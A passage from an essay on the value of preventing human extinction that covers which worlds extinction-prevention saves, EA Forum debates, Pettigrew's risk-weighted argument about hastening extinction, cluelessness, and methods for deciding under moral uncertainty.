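| Risk of existential catastrophe | 2% | 38% | 20% |
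| Risk after an effort that prevents one catastrophe in 20 | 1.9% | 36.1% | 19% |
| Risk after an effort that removes one percentage point everywhere | 1% | 37% | 19% |

If an effort prevents one catastrophe in 20, 95% of the worlds it saves are badly run, because 95% of catastrophes happen in badly run worlds. The future of a saved world is worth 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.19 = 0.019 on average, about a fifth of the general average of 0.10. The effort in the last row, which resembles deflecting an asteroid, saves as many well-run worlds as badly run ones, so the future of a world it saves is worth 0.10 on average.

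The future of a saved world can also be bad even when the average future is good. If the badly run world's future were worth −0.03, the average future would be worth 0.08, but a world saved by the first effort would be worth −0.019. MacAskill considers this possible because the conditions that bring a civilisation close to extinction may also make threats and astronomical suffering more likely. Such worlds are also likely to face further dangers, so people who prevent one catastrophe may only delay extinction.

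*Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* presents a more extreme version of this idea, arguing that preventing extinction mostly replaces the worst futures with ones that are only slightly better, and need not make an astronomically good future much more likely. This is plausible when a refuge leaves a handful of starving survivors, but much less plausible when people deflect an asteroid years in advance, since their world would carry on almost as if the asteroid had never existed.

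There are several reasons to doubt that the worlds we save are worse than average:

- Catastrophes can happen by accident. A false alarm that nearly starts a nuclear war is not much evidence that people are violent, as a reader of Trammell's essay pointed out. Trammell agreed that work against nuclear war might therefore differ less from asteroid deflection than the example suggests.
- People's efforts are evidence too. A world where many people work hard to restrain malicious groups may go on restraining them.
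- Danger and promise can have the same cause. If it is possible to get enormous abilities from a given amount of computing power, AI will be more dangerous, but the best uses of AI will also be more valuable. MacAskill finds this less persuasive than the reasons for pessimism but admits that the matter is debatable.

The effect can also work in reverse. Trammell notes that persuading people to care about more beings would reduce the risk of war only if it succeeded, so the worlds it saved would tend to be kinder than average. Lukas Gloor liked the argument but was not sure he had ever drawn a useful conclusion from it, and he found it a little suspicious to consider only worlds where one's own contribution makes the difference. That suspicion seems misplaced, since a donation does nothing for survival in the other worlds. It is hard to know what the saved worlds are like, but we can at least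 say that two efforts that lower the risk equally may not be equally good, and that we should most heavily discount those that protect us from one another without making us less dangerous.

### The forum debates of 2025 and 2026

The EA Forum, a website about how to do the most good, held an *Existential Choices Debate Week* in March 2025. Users voted on whether the next uncommitted researcher or donor should focus on reducing the chance of extinction or on improving the futures where we survive. In Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025), one voter wrote, "I genuinely have no idea," and the comments show no consensus.

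Supporters of preventing extinction mostly argued that it is easier than shaping the future. They could name specific dangers and ways to reduce them, but doubted that anyone could steer politics or values for more than a few decades. One asked for examples of projects from 20 years earlier that had aimed at the long-term future and still mattered. Toby Tremlett, who ran the discussion, said that a vision of the future that seemed fine a century ago would probably look bad today, so it may be wiser to make sure there is a future than to shape it.

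On the other side, many voters doubted that the future would be good by default, especially if people treated digital minds as they now treat livestock. Derek Shiller argued that almost everyone has reason to fear extinction, but few people are thinking about how to reach a worthwhile future. Michael St Jules, who sees no value in creating beings for their own sake, still favoured improving the future. He reasoned that preventing extinction would benefit the billions of people it saved, but that far more beings could have better or worse lives if humanity survives. Ozzie Gooen worried that work to improve the future could turn into a struggle for control, since if utilitarians secure 5% more of the universe, others get 5% less.

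Some of the disagreement came from the definition of extinction. The question defined it as the loss of all intelligent life originating on Earth, so an AI that killed and replaced us might count as survival. Moorhouse put the chance of extinction in this sense well below 1% this century, which would leave little for work to prevent extinction to achieve. MacAskill put the chance that such extinction becomes inevitable this century at 1% to 5%. Greg Colbourn, who thought AI successors would probably not matter morally, put the chance that a misaligned AI would wipe out the biosphere at about 90%. Tremlett proposed counting a takeover by an AI without consciousness as extinction, but Owen Cotton-Barratt objected that people would then need to agree on what is morally valuable before they could answer the question.

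In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), Mogensen pointed out that extinction is permanent, while the effects of better values and institutions may fade unless some event fixes them in place. MacAskill thought such an event was quite a bit more likely this century than extinction, because AI could enforce institutions indefinitely and settlers might be able to defend whole star systems against any newcomer. Mogensen's first reaction was that extinction was at least as likely. Whether effects last matters as much for the side effects of averting extinction as for deliberate improvements. A surveillance system or peace treaty that ends after 50 years does little harm or good over a million years.

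MacAskill also expected governments to spend more on preventing extinction as the dangers became obvious. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide which safety measures are worth their cost. At that rate, Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a one-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone in the country. Tremlett doubted that a figure used for small safety decisions could show what people would pay to prevent such a catastrophe. Another forum user, jackva, thought the debate had little practical use because few projects clearly do one of these things and not the other. The same user thought that discussing such a trade-off in public would alienate people.

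In Tremlett's *Better Futures Highlight Week* (2026), held on the forum in April, Moorhouse answered questions about the essays co-written with MacAskill. Moorhouse described a split that could become important once people have avoided the obvious AI catastrophes. Some people want a future whose values are recognisably human, while others think a great future would have to be radically different from the present, perhaps with AI successors in charge. The two groups might trade and compromise, but they could disagree deeply about what to do next.

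One participant questioned the essays' picture of a near-best future as a small island that we should try to reach. If we will probably miss the island, as the essays suggest, it may be better to think of society as a ship and improve it so that it drifts reliably towards better waters. This seems a sensible way to judge the side effects of preventing extinction, because we can more easily tell whether a treaty or a surveillance system makes society better at correcting its mistakes than whether it brings the best possible future closer.

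Another participant asked whether funders should radically cut spending on biological and nuclear risks, and got no reply. MacAskill's figures don't require such a cut, since they support significant work on both survival and flourishing. MacAskill expects that which of the two a person works on will often depend on what they are good at.

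## Caution about bad outcomes and probabilities too vague to use

People who agree on which futures would be good, and on how likely each one is, can still disagree about whether survival is worth the risk. Suppose that, in billions of units, extinction has a value of 0, while survival has a 90% chance of being worth +9,200 (the value the sample future adds on the total view) and a 10% chance of being worth −40,000. The expected value of survival is 0.9 × 9,200 − 0.1 × 40,000 = +4,280, so survival looks better. But many people would refuse a comparable gamble in their own lives, and they may think we should be at least as careful with everyone's future.

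### Giving worse outcomes more weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory called risk-weighted expected utility, which allows for this caution. We start from a gamble's worst outcome, then add the possible improvement on it, multiplied by a function *r* of the probability of getting that improvement. If the worse outcome is *L* and the better one is *H*, with probability *p*, the score is

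*L* + *r*(*p*) × (*H* − *L*).

If *r*(*p*) is *p*, this is the expected value. A cautious person might use *p*² instead. Survival then scores −40,000 + 0.81 × 49,200 = −148, so extinction is slightly better. Squaring the probability is the same as valuing a gamble at the expected result of the worse of two independent tries. We can also use *p*ᵏ, where a higher *k* means more caution. In this example, extinction is better once *k* exceeds about 1.96. If there are more than two outcomes, we start with the value of the worst and add each successive increase in value, multiplied by *r* of the probability of doing at least that well.

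Standard decision theory tells us to maximise expected utility, but this need not mean maximising expected moral value. Utility in that theory measures how strongly someone prefers an outcome, which need not rise in proportion to the outcome's moral value. Mogensen points out that if gambles can have infinitely many outcomes, natural extensions of the theory's axioms require utility to have upper and lower limits. Without these limits, someone could prefer a gamble to every one of its possible results. Total welfare has no limit, so bounded utility cannot keep rising in proportion to it.

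Mogensen suggests an S-shaped curve, on which people avoid risks if the world as a whole is very good and seek them if it is very bad. Whether human survival is worth the risk could then depend on how much happiness and suffering distant planets contain. But if the curve is gradual enough, even human survival might make too small a difference for the curve's shape to matter.

### Pettigrew's argument

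In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) applies Buchak's theory to longtermism, the view that securing and improving the long-term future are our most urgent priorities. He accepts the total view for the sake of argument and counts only human pleasure and pain. His argument has four premises.

1. The morally right choice is the one that the correct decision theory recommends, given some attitudes of your own and some that morality sets.
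2. The correct theory is risk-weighted expected utility.
3. Morality sets the values of outcomes, but you should use your own probabilities and your own attitude to risk, as long as they are reasonable.
4. On present evidence, if you are moderately cautious, making extinction more likely scores higher than doing nothing or making it less likely.

It follows that moderately cautious people ought to make extinction more likely. Pettigrew defends the first two premises by saying that consequentialism, the view that acts should be judged by their results, specifies which results are best but not how to choose when we are uncertain what will happen. To defend the fourth premise, he uses a model with four possible futures. One unit of value is a year of human life at an extraordinarily high level of happiness. The last column gives each future's weight when *k* is 1.5.

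| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | About 99% | About 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | About 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

The long futures last a billion years, with ten billion people alive at a time. Pettigrew imagines a donation that could raise or lower the probability of extinction by one in 100,000. Lowering it adds about a billion units of expected value. But with the adjusted weights, the miserable future counts almost five times as much as the happy one, although it is a hundred times less likely, so raising the probability of extinction scores higher. Mogensen calculates that any *k* above about 1.38 makes extinction better than survival in this model. A *k* that high does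 not require extreme caution. For example, a birdwatcher with a *k* of 1.5 would rather see 72 new species for certain than have an 80% chance of seeing 100 and a 20% chance of none.

Pettigrew finds that the ranking stays the same whatever the probability of extinction. Changes to other numbers can reverse it. If art, science and other achievements made the happy future between two and three times as valuable, the ranking would reverse at a *k* of 1.5, though at 1.6 even eight times would not be enough. It would also reverse at 1.5 if the miserable future had a probability of one in 100 million instead of one in ten million. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish between those two probabilities, so the model shows only that moderate caution *can* favour extinction.

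Pettigrew does not recommend acting on the argument, and he hopes that nobody will redirect their donations because of it. He expects many readers to conclude that the total view or consequentialism must be wrong, but is undecided himself. He wants longtermists to give up the assumption that, once we know what is good, we are morally required to maximise its expected value.

### Whose attitude to risk should count

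Pettigrew's second version of the argument applies to everyone, however willing they are to take risks. It replaces the third premise with the claim that we should combine the attitudes to risk of everyone we might affect, giving extra weight to the cautious. He takes the idea from Buchak, who argues in *Weighing the risks of climate change* that climate policy should give more weight to the worse possible consequences. In her view, when we choose for people whose attitudes we do not know, we should assume the greatest caution that is still reasonable. She thinks that caring five times as much about the worse half of the possibilities as about the better half is close to the limit of what is reasonable. Squaring the probability means caring three times as much, which is well within that limit.

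Pettigrew supports his version with the case of a lead climber who is roped to seven others and cannot consult them. Going on might take the group to the summit or badly injure them all. Five of the eight would take the risk and three would not, and he thinks the leader should turn back. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, suggest a simpler explanation, that we should not expose people to serious harm without their consent. This also explains why a doctor may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing how cautious the patient is.

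Respecting people's caution can conflict with maximising total welfare. Suppose we can give Asa and Bea 2 units of welfare each, or toss a coin and give one of them 5 and the other nothing. If each squares the probability of getting 5, each values the coin toss at 1.25 and prefers the certain 2. But the coin toss is sure to produce a total of 5 instead of 4, so on the total view it is better whatever our attitude to risk.

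We could respect Asa's and Bea's wishes by working out each person's risk-weighted welfare first and then adding up the results. But this method fails for people who may never exist, because they have no level of welfare in the outcomes where they are absent. In a choice about human survival, nearly everyone belongs to this group. In *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2022) concludes that no known way of combining people's interests both respects their attitudes to risk when the population is fixed and gives acceptable results when it varies.

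Pettigrew replies in *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023) that we have to justify to Asa and Bea only the attitude to risk we used, not the choice itself, since they were thinking of their own welfare and we were thinking of total welfare. This makes his position consistent but much less appealing. People who object to a gamble are unlikely to be satisfied that we were as cautious about total welfare as they are about what happens to them.

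Our choices also affect which attitudes to risk future people will have. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine someone who can have a child now or in ten years. A child born now is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy, and will grow up cautious. A child born later will certainly have a satisfactory life, but will grow up to love risk. Either choice will turn out to have been wrong by the resulting child's attitude, because caution favours waiting and love of risk favours having the child now. Pettigrew answers that, in the case of extinction, most people are cautious and will probably remain so whichever future we get. That may be true, but it is a guess about people who could live millions of years from now.

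### Whether extinction is the cautious choice

The objections so far do not refute the first version of the argument, since someone may simply be cautious. But a cautious person also has to consider what could go wrong after extinction. Mogensen points out that Pettigrew's model treats extinction as safe because it leaves out other animals and any civilisation that might replace ours. In the invented example, suppose extinction had a 5% chance of leading to a successor civilisation worth −5,000. With squared probabilities, extinction's score would fall from 0 to about −490, below survival's −148.

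Even if nothing followed us, we would still be uncertain about welfare in the rest of the universe. Buchak's theory ranks whole outcomes from worst to best, so this uncertainty affects the score even if we can do nothing about it. Suppose welfare elsewhere is equally likely to total −100,000 or +100,000, whatever happens here. Extinction scores −50,000 and survival about −47,900, so survival is better. Mogensen adds to Pettigrew's model a 20% chance that welfare elsewhere totals −10²⁵ and a 20% chance that it totals +10²⁵. Survival is then better even for an extremely cautious person with a *k* of 21.

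Other gambles can have the same effect. A coin toss that loses 1 unit or gains 2 scores −0.25 with squared probabilities, so a cautious person refuses it. But a hundred separate tosses have only a 0.04% chance of an overall loss, and hardly anyone would refuse the whole set. Stefánsson, in *Longtermism and social risk-taking*, argues that governments that take a long view should therefore accept more risks. His argument applies less well to human survival, because a permanent dictatorship would ruin every later generation together, so the generations would not be separate gambles. Mogensen's point does not need many gambles, but it makes our verdict on human survival depend on guesses about aliens we will never meet. That seems as much a reason to doubt Buchak's theory as to be less afraid of survival.

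Kowalczyk and Venkatesh accept that a cautious person may want above all to avoid a long miserable future. But they think working directly against its causes, such as permanent dictatorship and factory farming, might be better. For the same reduction in the chance of misery, making good or mediocre futures more likely is better than making extinction more likely, whatever one's attitude to risk. They also doubt that anyone could bring about extinction peacefully and, like the suffering-focused authors, warn that a failed attempt could make a miserable future more likely.

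Caution can also weaken the argument for leaving the decision to our successors. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine two planets that have a 30% chance of both becoming dystopias, worth −100 each, and a 70% chance of both becoming utopias, worth +100 each. On Buchak's theory with squared probabilities, each planet scores −2, so a cautious humanity would rather have neither. If humanity waits before dying out, it has an even chance of gaining the technology to prevent civilisation on the other planet too. But waiting scores −15.5, while dying out immediately leaves only the other planet's gamble, which scores −2. Waiting halves the chances of both the best and the worst outcomes, but the theory reduces the weight of the best outcome by more. On Buchak's theory, it can therefore be better to give up the chance to prevent the gamble that made humanity want to die out.

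### When probabilities are too vague

All these calculations use exact probabilities, which nobody has for the distant future. In the invented example, survival has a positive expected value if the probability of the bad outcome is below about 18.7%, and a negative one if it is higher. If the evidence supports only a range from 5% to 25%, the expected value of survival falls from +6,740 to −3,100 across that range. Under a common rule for such cases, one option is better than another only if it is at least as good on every probability in the range and better on some. Neither survival nor extinction is better under this rule. They are not equally good either, because survival would still not be better if 100 units were added to its value.

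Philosophers call someone in this position clueless. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a choice between two charities. One saves a child from malaria, worth 10 units, and the other grants a sick child's wish, worth 1. Saving lives may also affect population and therefore resource use. Future generations would lose 100 units if resources ran out and gain 50 if they did not. The chance of resources running out is 30% if we grant the wish, but anywhere from 30% to 80% if we save the life. Granting the wish therefore has an expected value of 6 units, while saving the life has one between −60 and +15, so we cannot say which is better.

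Most people would still save the child. Kollin and colleagues defend this by "bracketing", setting aside the effects we are clueless about and deciding on the rest. The simplest version leaves out each person for whom we cannot tell which option is better. But suppose an act will make either Ann or Ben gain 10 and the other lose 9, we have no idea which, and Cal will certainly lose 0.5. If we leave out Ann and Ben, we reject the act because of Cal, although total welfare is certain to rise by 0.5. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer to use the largest groups of people for whom, taken together, we *can* say which option is better. Here that group includes all three, so we accept the act.

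For extinction, bracketing would probably leave out future generations and count the deaths of people now alive. The earlier estimates of what it costs to save existing people's years of life would then be relevant even to someone who thinks future people matter just as much. Kollin and colleagues expect bracketing to favour work with more immediate benefits. But bracketing can rank options in a circle, so they propose a rule for sequences of choices to stop people with such rankings from giving up value for nothing.

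Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who defend longtermism, doubt that our probabilities are vague enough to undermine it. For example, they say that no reasonable range of estimates includes $100 of AI safety spending saving only 0.001 lives in expectation. Kollin and colleagues reply that even if we know extinction would be bad, we may not know which actions make it less likely. Reducing nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence, and research meant to prevent pandemics could help someone make a weapon. These examples justify wide ranges for some projects, but the concern is weaker for projects such as stockpiling protective equipment, which have fewer ways to backfire.

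### Consequences nobody has thought of

Our estimates leave out some consequences because nobody has thought of them, and we can picture others only vaguely, such as "AI takes over". In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that we should therefore use ranges of expected value so wide that we cannot compare any two strategies by their total effects. In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) supports this conclusion by arguing that to prefer one act to another for the sake of everyone affected, we need grounds to expect that a perfectly rational version of ourselves would give the first a higher expected value. DiGiovanni argues that we have no such grounds because our picture of the consequences for the whole universe is too coarse.

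A common reply is that we have to do something, so we may as well follow our best guess. DiGiovanni answers that having to choose does not give us a reason to think one option is better for the world. We can still follow other values, such as honesty and compassion, or save our resources until we know more.

A better reply is that if our best guesses about what does good are even slightly more reliable than chance, following them should do better on average than ignoring them. DiGiovanni objects that we have no record of success with questions this large, and that people may mostly notice the possibilities they find interesting. Such a bias could make our guesses worse than chance. But they could still be slightly better than chance, and someone who thinks this is more likely has some reason to follow them.

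Another reply is that unknown good and bad effects cancel out. In the invented example, suppose survival has an unforeseen effect worth either +20,000 or −20,000. If the two are equally likely, the expected value stays at +4,280. If the bad effect has a probability of 61%, the expected value falls to −120. We can't conclude that the chances are exactly equal just because we know nothing about them, and DiGiovanni points out that discovering one new consideration could mean the effects no longer cancel out.

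It is also hard to say when our understanding is too coarse to use. We make everyday decisions without foreseeing all their effects, and *The Train to Arbitraryland* objects that no clear line separates cases where we may trust a best guess from cases where we must suspend judgment. DiGiovanni would suspend judgment when the answer depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. But the ends of a range can be arbitrary too. If the range in the example ran from 5% to 18% instead of from 5% to 25%, survival would be better at every probability in the range. Someone who finds it arbitrary to settle on 12% should find an upper limit of 25% just as hard to justify.

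## Deciding under uncertainty between moral views

Someone could know exactly what the future would contain and still not know whether survival would be good, because they are unsure which moral view is right. In the sample future, survival adds 9,200 billion units on the total view and subtracts 600 billion on negative utilitarianism. A person who finds both views credible still has to decide what to do about extinction risk.

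Some philosophers answer that this person should simply follow whichever view is true. As Greaves and Ord point out, that is no help to someone who doesn't know which one it is. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, propose treating moral uncertainty much like uncertainty about facts. They call the strength of the reasons for an option, according to a given view, its choiceworthiness. To find an option's expected choiceworthiness, we multiply its choiceworthiness on each view by our credence in that view and add up the results:

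expected choiceworthiness = Σ *c*ᵢ × *v*ᵢ,

where *c*ᵢ is our credence in view *i* and *v*ᵢ is the option's choiceworthiness on that view. We then choose the option with the highest total.

On this rule, the stakes matter as well as how likely each view is. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, imagine someone who is 60% confident that eating meat is fine and 40% confident that it is as bad as cannibalism. If this person only slightly prefers the taste of meat, they should probably not eat it, even though they think eating it is more likely fine than not.

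### Putting moral views on one scale

We can add up the results only if a unit on one view is comparable with a unit on another. Greaves and Ord compare population A, which has 4 people at welfare level 50, with population B, which has 16 people at level 25. A has the higher average, but B has the higher total (400 rather than 200). If we give equal credence to the average and total views, B seems better by ½ × 200 − ½ × 25 = 87.5. But we could multiply every number on the average view by a million without changing which populations it ranks as better, or by what proportion. A would then be better by about 12.5 million.

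Sceptics conclude that such comparisons are meaningless, which would leave expected choiceworthiness undefined. Others have suggested three ways to make them.

Content-based approaches match the units on something that the views agree about. The total view and presentism agree about the value of helping people who already exist, so we can give a unit of welfare for an existing person the same value on both. But there may be more than one way to match the units. For the earlier example of a person with 60% credence in the total view and 40% in a view that gives suffering 50 times as much weight as happiness, the expected value of −2,560 billion for survival assumed that a unit of happiness has the same value on both views. If a unit of suffering has the same value on both instead, survival is worth only −404 billion on the second view, and its expected value is +5,358 billion. Which match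 is right depends on whether, on the second view, suffering matters more than total utilitarians think or happiness matters less.

Structural approaches give each view's scores the same spread, for instance the same variance, regardless of what the view is about, so that views with equal credence have equal influence. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, objects that this ignores how much is at stake. Baker imagines someone with equal credence in Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the poor and in Dudeism, a religion, based on a comic film, that recommends taking it easy. This person should surely spend much more on the poor than on bowling, but equal spread gives both views the same influence.

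MacAskill and colleagues argue that each fully specified moral view already places options on a universal scale shared by all views. If so, two versions of negative utilitarianism could agree on every ranking and ratio yet differ a hundredfold in how much suffering matters, and we should divide our credence between them. This explains what a comparison between views could mean, but not how much credence to give each version.

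### The extinction case

Greaves and Ord consider an action that would make everyone now alive slightly better off but might cause extinction. On a person-affecting view that counts only existing people, taking the action is better if the risk to them is small enough to ignore. On the total view, whether it is better depends on how many future people extinction would prevent from existing.

The next table applies their case to the sample future. It assumes that Risky gives each of the eight billion people now alive another 0.05 units of welfare (0.4 billion in total) and raises the probability of extinction by one in 100,000. The mix of good and terrible lives is the same in every row, and existing people's welfare has the same value on both views.

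| Future people if humanity survives | Expected future welfare lost on the total view | Safe is better if credence in the total view exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 billion | 0.092 billion | Never better |
| 10,000 billion | 0.92 billion | 43% |
| 100,000 billion | 9.2 billion | 4.3% |
| 1 million billion | 92 billion | 0.43% |

Even a total utilitarian should take the risk in the first row, while even someone who is 99% sure that only existing people count should refuse it in the last row. The gain to existing people is 0.4 billion units in every row, but the possible loss on the total view grows in proportion to the future population.

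The other views that Greaves and Ord include do not change this result. On the average and variable value views, there is a limit to how much the loss of future people can matter, and on presentism and necessitarianism it does not matter. The same is true of prioritarian versions of all these views. If the total view has any credence, a large enough future therefore makes Safe the better choice, whatever the exchange rate between the views. This assumes that the exchange rate does not change with the size of the population, which rules out some structural approaches.

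In Greaves and Ord's example, everyone gives up 0.1% of their welfare to make extinction slightly less likely. The total view determines the choice here even if credence in it is only about 1% of credence in person-affecting views. In another example, people make sacrifices for a century to settle 100,000 planets, and the total view determines the choice at a credence of about one in 100 million.

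They leave out several kinds of view, which they admit is a serious restriction:

- views that only rank outcomes, without implying how much better one is than another
- views on which some outcomes are not comparable, or on which the ranking goes in a circle
- views on which an outcome's value depends on whether it is the one that actually happens

Greaves and Ord's result does not cover incomparable outcomes. This matters especially here because many defenders of the procreation asymmetry think that adding good lives is neutral in the sense that the outcomes with and without those lives are incomparable. The result therefore does not show what someone with credence in such a view should do.

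The decision depends on the average of the critical-level views one finds credible, including the total view. With equal credence in levels of 0 and 20, survival in the sample future would be worth −800 billion, and a larger future would lower that value further.

### Suffering-focused views that add up suffering

A view that favors Risky can avoid being outweighed only if Risky's advantage on that view grows without limit as the future population grows. Greaves and Ord doubt that any serious view meets this condition. They mention a "Reverse Total View", which gives every outcome the negative of its value on the Total View, but only as a mathematical possibility that nobody should believe.

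DiGiovanni points out that suffering-focused views can meet this condition. If the sample future were ten times as large, survival would be worth +92,000 billion on the total view and −6,000 billion on negative utilitarianism. Both values grow tenfold, so the size of the future does not favour either view. Some less extreme views behave similarly. Suppose the value of happy lives approaches a ceiling of 2,000 billion, while every terrible life counts in full. The sample future could then be worth up to +1,400 billion, but one ten times as large would be worth at most −4,000 billion. DiGiovanni accepts that Greaves and Ord were not arguing against such views, but worries that other people will use their result to do so.

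For someone torn between the total view and negative utilitarianism, the result depends on the exchange rate.

| Suffering-focused view | What survival adds in the sample future | Extinction is better if credence in this view exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Negative utilitarianism, with the total view's unit | −600 billion | 94% |
| The same, also counting the suffering in good lives | −4,620 billion | 67% |
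| Equal credence in the first row's unit and one 100 times as large | −30,300 billion | 23% |
| Negative utilitarianism, with a unit 100 times as large | −60,000 billion | 13% |

The first threshold comes from 9,200 / (9,200 + 600), and the last from 9,200 / (9,200 + 60,000). If the negative view's unit were about 15 times as large as the total view's, the two views would balance at equal credence.

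On views that let happiness outweigh torment, a world with vast numbers of tormented people can still be wonderful. DiGiovanni sees no reason to think that such a world is less horrific on suffering-focused views than it is wonderful on these views. That would justify a unit large enough to make the views evenly matched, but it is also hard to find a reason for exactly that unit. The most natural choice seems to be to match the views on the badness of suffering, which they both recognise, and this gives the threshold of 94%. Someone who thinks that total utilitarians badly underestimate what torment is like will choose a larger unit.

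The effect that moral uncertainty should have on a person's view of survival therefore depends on where they start. A committed negative utilitarian who begins to take the total view seriously should become more favourable to survival, while a total utilitarian who begins to take suffering-focused views seriously should become less so. DiGiovanni also cites MacAskill and colleagues' observation that some plausible views give suffering more weight than happiness but no reasonable view gives it less. Someone who is uncertain should therefore act as if suffering counts for at least slightly more. For example, suppose someone has equal credence in two views, which give suffering weights of 1 and 20. If a unit of happiness has the same value on both, the average weight is 10.5, which is below the 16.3 at which survival in the sample future becomes bad.

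### Other rules for the same choice

We can avoid comparing units by following the view in which we have most credence, a rule called "my favourite theory". But the answer then depends on how we count views. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine someone with 10% credence in egoism and 90% in utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten versions. Each version has only 9%, so this person has to follow egoism, even when the result is wrong according to all ten versions of utilitarianism. We could instead choose the option most likely to be permissible, but neither rule accounts for how much is at stake.

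Newberry and Ord develop Bostrom's idea of an imaginary parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to our credence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote, believing that a lottery will decide the result, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. Even a large majority can therefore gain from a deal with a small minority. In fact the option with the most votes wins, so an option with very little support can't be chosen by chance.

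Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a formula from bargaining theory. For each moral view, we work out how much better each option is than a "disagreement point", the result if there is no deal. We raise each gain to the power of our credence in that view. We then multiply the results for each option and choose the option with the highest product. An option that brings no gain on one of the views therefore scores zero.

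These rules differ most when both views rate the same option fairly highly. Suppose a donor can fund one of three projects. The effects are invented, and the scores are in billions of units.

| Project | Effect | Total view | Negative utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | Lowers extinction risk by one percentage point | +92 | −6 |
| Peace work | Lowers extinction risk by half a point and prevents 0.9 billion terrible lives | +73 | +24 |
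| Suffering prevention | Prevents 1 billion terrible lives | +30 | +30 |

The next table shows what each rule implies, both for a simple choice between survival and extinction and for the donor. The bargaining rule uses the worst available score on each view as the disagreement point.

| Rule | Extinction is chosen over survival if credence in negative utilitarianism exceeds | Peace work is chosen if that credence is between |
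|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness, same unit | 94% | 39% and 88% |
| Expected choiceworthiness, negative unit 100 times as large | 13% | 0.6% and 7% |
| My favourite theory | 50% | Never |
| Equal variance | 50% | 28% and 81% |
| Moral parliament | 50% | 31% and 83% |
| Bargaining | A lottery at any credence | 31% and 83% |

With only two options, giving every theory equal variance leads to the same choice as following the favourite theory, and the delegates in a moral parliament have nothing to bargain over. The bargaining approach recommends a lottery between the two options, so someone with 40% credence in negative utilitarianism should accept a 40% chance of extinction, though few people would want to decide humanity's survival by lottery.

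Peace work does well on every rule except "my favourite theory". Suppose the donor has 60% credence in the total view and 40% in negative utilitarianism. A lottery between biosecurity and suffering prevention, weighted by credence, would be worth 67.2 on the total view and 8.4 on the negative view. Peace work is better than the lottery on both views, so all the delegates have a reason to vote for it.

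A simpler approach is to divide one's money between the views. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, explores a version of bargaining in which each view gets resources in proportion to our credence in it. The Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* considers a donor torn between global health and the long-term future, for whom one plausible proposal is to give 60% to global health. But dividing the money is only a starting point, because another option may be better on both views. If the donor in the earlier example spent 60% on biosecurity and 40% on suffering prevention, the expected scores would be the same as for the lottery, so the split would be worse than peace work on both views.

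Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find two problems with their proposal. First, it implies that dividing the money is no better than tossing a weighted coin for all of it, but people who like to divide their donations would not usually be happy with a coin toss. Second, the result depends on whether we consider choices separately or together. In their example, Jenny is equally confident in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She has to decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. Under the proposal, she should toss a coin for each choice if she considers them separately. If she considers them together, she should let the two people die and give the money to reducing extinction risk, because the choice about killing matters far more on common-sense morality and the choice about the donation matters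 far more on total utilitarianism.

The moral parliament has a similar problem. When delegates vote on one issue at a time, they cannot concede issues that matter little to them in return for getting their way on issues that matter a lot. Considering every choice in one's life together would solve this, but nobody could do it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt concluded in 2019 that bargaining was probably worse than at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. In the abstract of the later version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, they call it an open question whether bargaining is better or worse than expected choiceworthiness with a structural comparison.

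### Whether fanaticism discredits the rule

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness can let a view that we think is almost certainly false decide what we do. Baker gives an example in which someone is 99.999% confident in a moderate view and 0.001% confident in a fanatical one. One option scores 10 on the moderate view and 5 on the fanatical one, while the other scores 5 and 1,000,000. The expected scores are about 10 and 15, so by this standard the person should choose the option that the fanatical view favors.

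The problem is worse if the stakes are infinite. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. Doug has 1% credence in a view on which no benefit could ever justify lying. If lying is infinitely bad on that view, he should let the ten people die. But he should also have some credence in a view on which letting them die is infinitely bad, so neither option has a defined expected value. They reply that tiny chances of infinite outcomes, such as a heaven open only to churchgoers, cause the same problem when we are uncertain about facts. They expect the same solution to work for both, though they think nobody has found a fully satisfactory one.

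Another suggestion is to match utilitarianism with the absolutist view by treating lying as equally bad on both. If saving a life is then worth correspondingly more on utilitarianism, utilitarianism has infinite stakes too. Even a little credence in this version of utilitarianism can make lying the better choice.

We can treat a threshold view on which a life at −30 crosses the threshold in the same way. If a good life has the same finite value on the total and threshold views, any credence in the threshold view makes survival infinitely bad. If we instead match the views on the badness of a terrible life, the sample future is as good as preventing about 307 billion terrible lives on the total view, and as bad as adding 20 billion on the threshold view. Survival is then better as long as our credence in the total view is more than about a fifteenth of our credence in the threshold view.

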